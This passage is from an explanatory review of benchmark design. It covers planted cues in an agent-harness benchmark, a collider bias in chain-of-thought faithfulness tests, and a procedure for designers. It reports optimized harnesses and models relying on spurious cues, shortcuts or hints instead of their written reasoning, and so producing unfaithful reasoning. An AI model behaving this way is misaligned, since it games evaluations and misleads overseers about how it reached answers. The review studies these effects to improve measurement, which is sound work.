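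To plant the cues, they changed only the evidence documents. For each feature, both evidence documents are favourable in 24 of the 32 questions and one is favourable in the other 8, so 56 of the 64 evidence documents are favourable. Half of the distractors (160) are favourable, as before. A document with the favourable level now has a 26% chance (56/216) of being evidence, compared with 5% (8/168) for one with the unfavourable level. If the label is whether a document is evidence, these are label-generated cues.

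To audit the construction, Zhu and colleagues wrote ten changes. Five are neutralizing changes, which each return one feature to its balanced levels and together restore the balanced version. The other five are placebos that alter line endings, the order of metadata, trailing spaces, the order of low-ranked distractors and section labels. For each change, a program calculated every answer twice, from the underlying records and from the documents as displayed, and the two results had to match. The program also checked that an agent needs both evidence documents, by testing whether replacing either one would change the answer.

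This rules out edits that accidentally change the task. But the audit covers only the documents, and Zhu and colleagues report no agent scores under the placebos or the single neutralizing changes. So we do not know how much a score moves when only something irrelevant changes, or which of the five features matters most.

Those scores would have been useful because even the unoptimized starting harness does much worse on the balanced version. Its accuracy was 81.9% with the cues and 15.2% without them. Reliance on the cues may explain much of this drop, but the limit on opening files probably contributes. An agent may open files six times, and each opening shows three of a document's six records. In the balanced version, one of the two evidence documents always has its key records in the second half, so every question needs an extra opening. With the cues in place, only a quarter of the questions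 do.

Zhu and colleagues account for the difference in difficulty by comparing gains over the starting harness. HarnessEvolve, an existing optimization method, gained 11.7 points with the cues and 3.0 without them, which suggests that most of its gain depended on the cues. Their own method, CHASE, rejects harnesses whose gains shrink too much when the presentation of the tasks changes. It gained 5.3 points with the cues and 23.1 without them. The gains are not fully comparable, because a harness that starts at 82% can gain at most 18 points, while one that starts at 15% can gain 85.

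### When scoring creates a collider

A well-built test can still give a distorted result if the designer scores only some of the answers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) examines this problem for chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. One test of faithfulness changes a step in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as it should. Some published analyses include only questions the model originally answered correctly.

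A model can reach a correct answer through its written reasoning or through a shortcut, so correctness is a collider (reasoning → correct ← shortcut). Keeping only the correct answers makes the two causes dependent. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses its reasoning on 50 of them. A shortcut is available on 20% of those 50 and on 20% of the other 50. Either route always gives the right answer, and the model is otherwise wrong.

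| | Shortcut available | No shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses its reasoning | 10 correct | 40 correct |
| Model does not use its reasoning | 10 correct | 40 wrong |

If the test works perfectly, the model is faithful on 50 of all 100 questions (50%) and on 50 of the 60 it answers correctly (83%). Among all the questions, a shortcut is available on 20%, whether or not the model uses its reasoning. Among the correct answers, a shortcut is available on 20% of those where the model uses its reasoning and on 100% of those where it does not.

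The distortion can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model uses its reasoning on 60 questions and has a shortcut available on 80% of the other 40. It answers 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 92 questions correctly, and 60 of those answers (65%) are faithful. The second model is more faithful than the first (60% compared with 50% of all questions) but gets a lower score (65% compared with 83%).

Under these assumptions, Pan and Pan derive three predictions:

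- The gap between the two ways of scoring shrinks as shortcuts become more common.
- It is largest at an intermediate level of reliance on reasoning. With shortcuts available on 20% of questions, the peak comes when the model uses its reasoning on 31% of them.
- Two models can swap ranks.

They did not test any of these on real models. Their simulations reproduced the first two, but this checked only the implementation, because the simulated data came from the same formulas.

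They did measure the gap itself on arithmetic problems. GLM-5.3 answered 515 of 1,000 problems correctly and passed the faithfulness test on 299 of those, or 58.1%. It passed on 507 of all 1,000 problems, or 50.7%, so scoring only correct answers raised the result by 7.4 points. The gap was 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points for three other models, and the confidence intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero.

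There is little reason to attribute these gaps to the collider. Pan and Pan's detector found no shortcut use in the main experiments, though it would miss a model that silently copied a correct hint, and 72% of the hints were correct. A simpler explanation is that some problems are easier than others. The researchers presented the edited problem as a separate task, and the model passed if it gave the new right answer. A model that can solve an easy problem can usually solve a slightly altered version too, so correct answers and passes are correlated even without a shortcut. The number of steps that could be edited accounts for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained. With this design, the test may also measure just accuracy on a second problem rather than faithfulness.

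A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence that the filter removes cases in which relying on a cue leads to a wrong answer. When prompted to rely on a stated value that was wrong, DeepSeek-v4-pro did so in all 12 cases and answered every one incorrectly. The filter scores only correct answers, so it would discard them all. In an earlier run, GLM-5.3 followed a hint in 5 of 50 cases. The hint was right each time, so the filter would keep all five.

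The flip rates for planted cues in *HullProbe* have the same problem, because they cover only correct predictions. In the example with 95 and 42 correct answers, repainting changes the prediction for 53 of the 100 images, but the flip rate among correct predictions is 39%. However, Mohammad and Younis repeated their comparison of training methods on natural ships without this restriction, measuring changes in probability on a fixed set of 104 ships. Again, none of the methods that work without group labels lowered the hull's share.

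### A procedure for benchmark designers

These studies suggest the following steps.

1. Build a version in which the cue predicts nothing, then add the cue. Zhu and colleagues could say exactly how informative each feature was because they started from balanced counts.
2. Recalculate the right answers after every edit, including the placebos. Their audit did this for all ten changes. Check too that removing the cue does not make the task harder in some other way, as the limit on opening files probably did.
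3. Train a model on the planted cue and confirm that it uses the cue before testing the measure on it. For Mohammad and Younis, a worst-group accuracy below chance supplied this evidence.
4. Train another model with the same cue assigned at random, and treat its reading as the floor. The watermark on the ships gave 0.08, so a reading of that size would not be good evidence of reliance.
5. Run the placebo edits through the model as well as through the answer checker. In the ship experiments, same-type swaps accounted for about two thirds of the raw effect.
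6. Vary the strength of one cue and keep its appearance and position fixed. The three car cues differed in all of these, which makes their readings hard to interpret.
7. Score every example, right or wrong, and decide in advance how to count missing answers. Pan and Pan found that counting them as failures widened the gap by 0.1 to 0.8 points.
8. After searching for the edit that does the most damage, measure its effect again on new examples. In an experiment with questions about government finance documents, Zhu and colleagues found an edit that reduced a harness's gain by 10.2 points on the tasks used for the search but by only 4.2 points on new ones. This was below their threshold of 7.5, so they did not adopt it.
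9. On natural data, report the smallest change that the test could have detected. For the hull's share, Mohammad and Younis put it at about 0.04.
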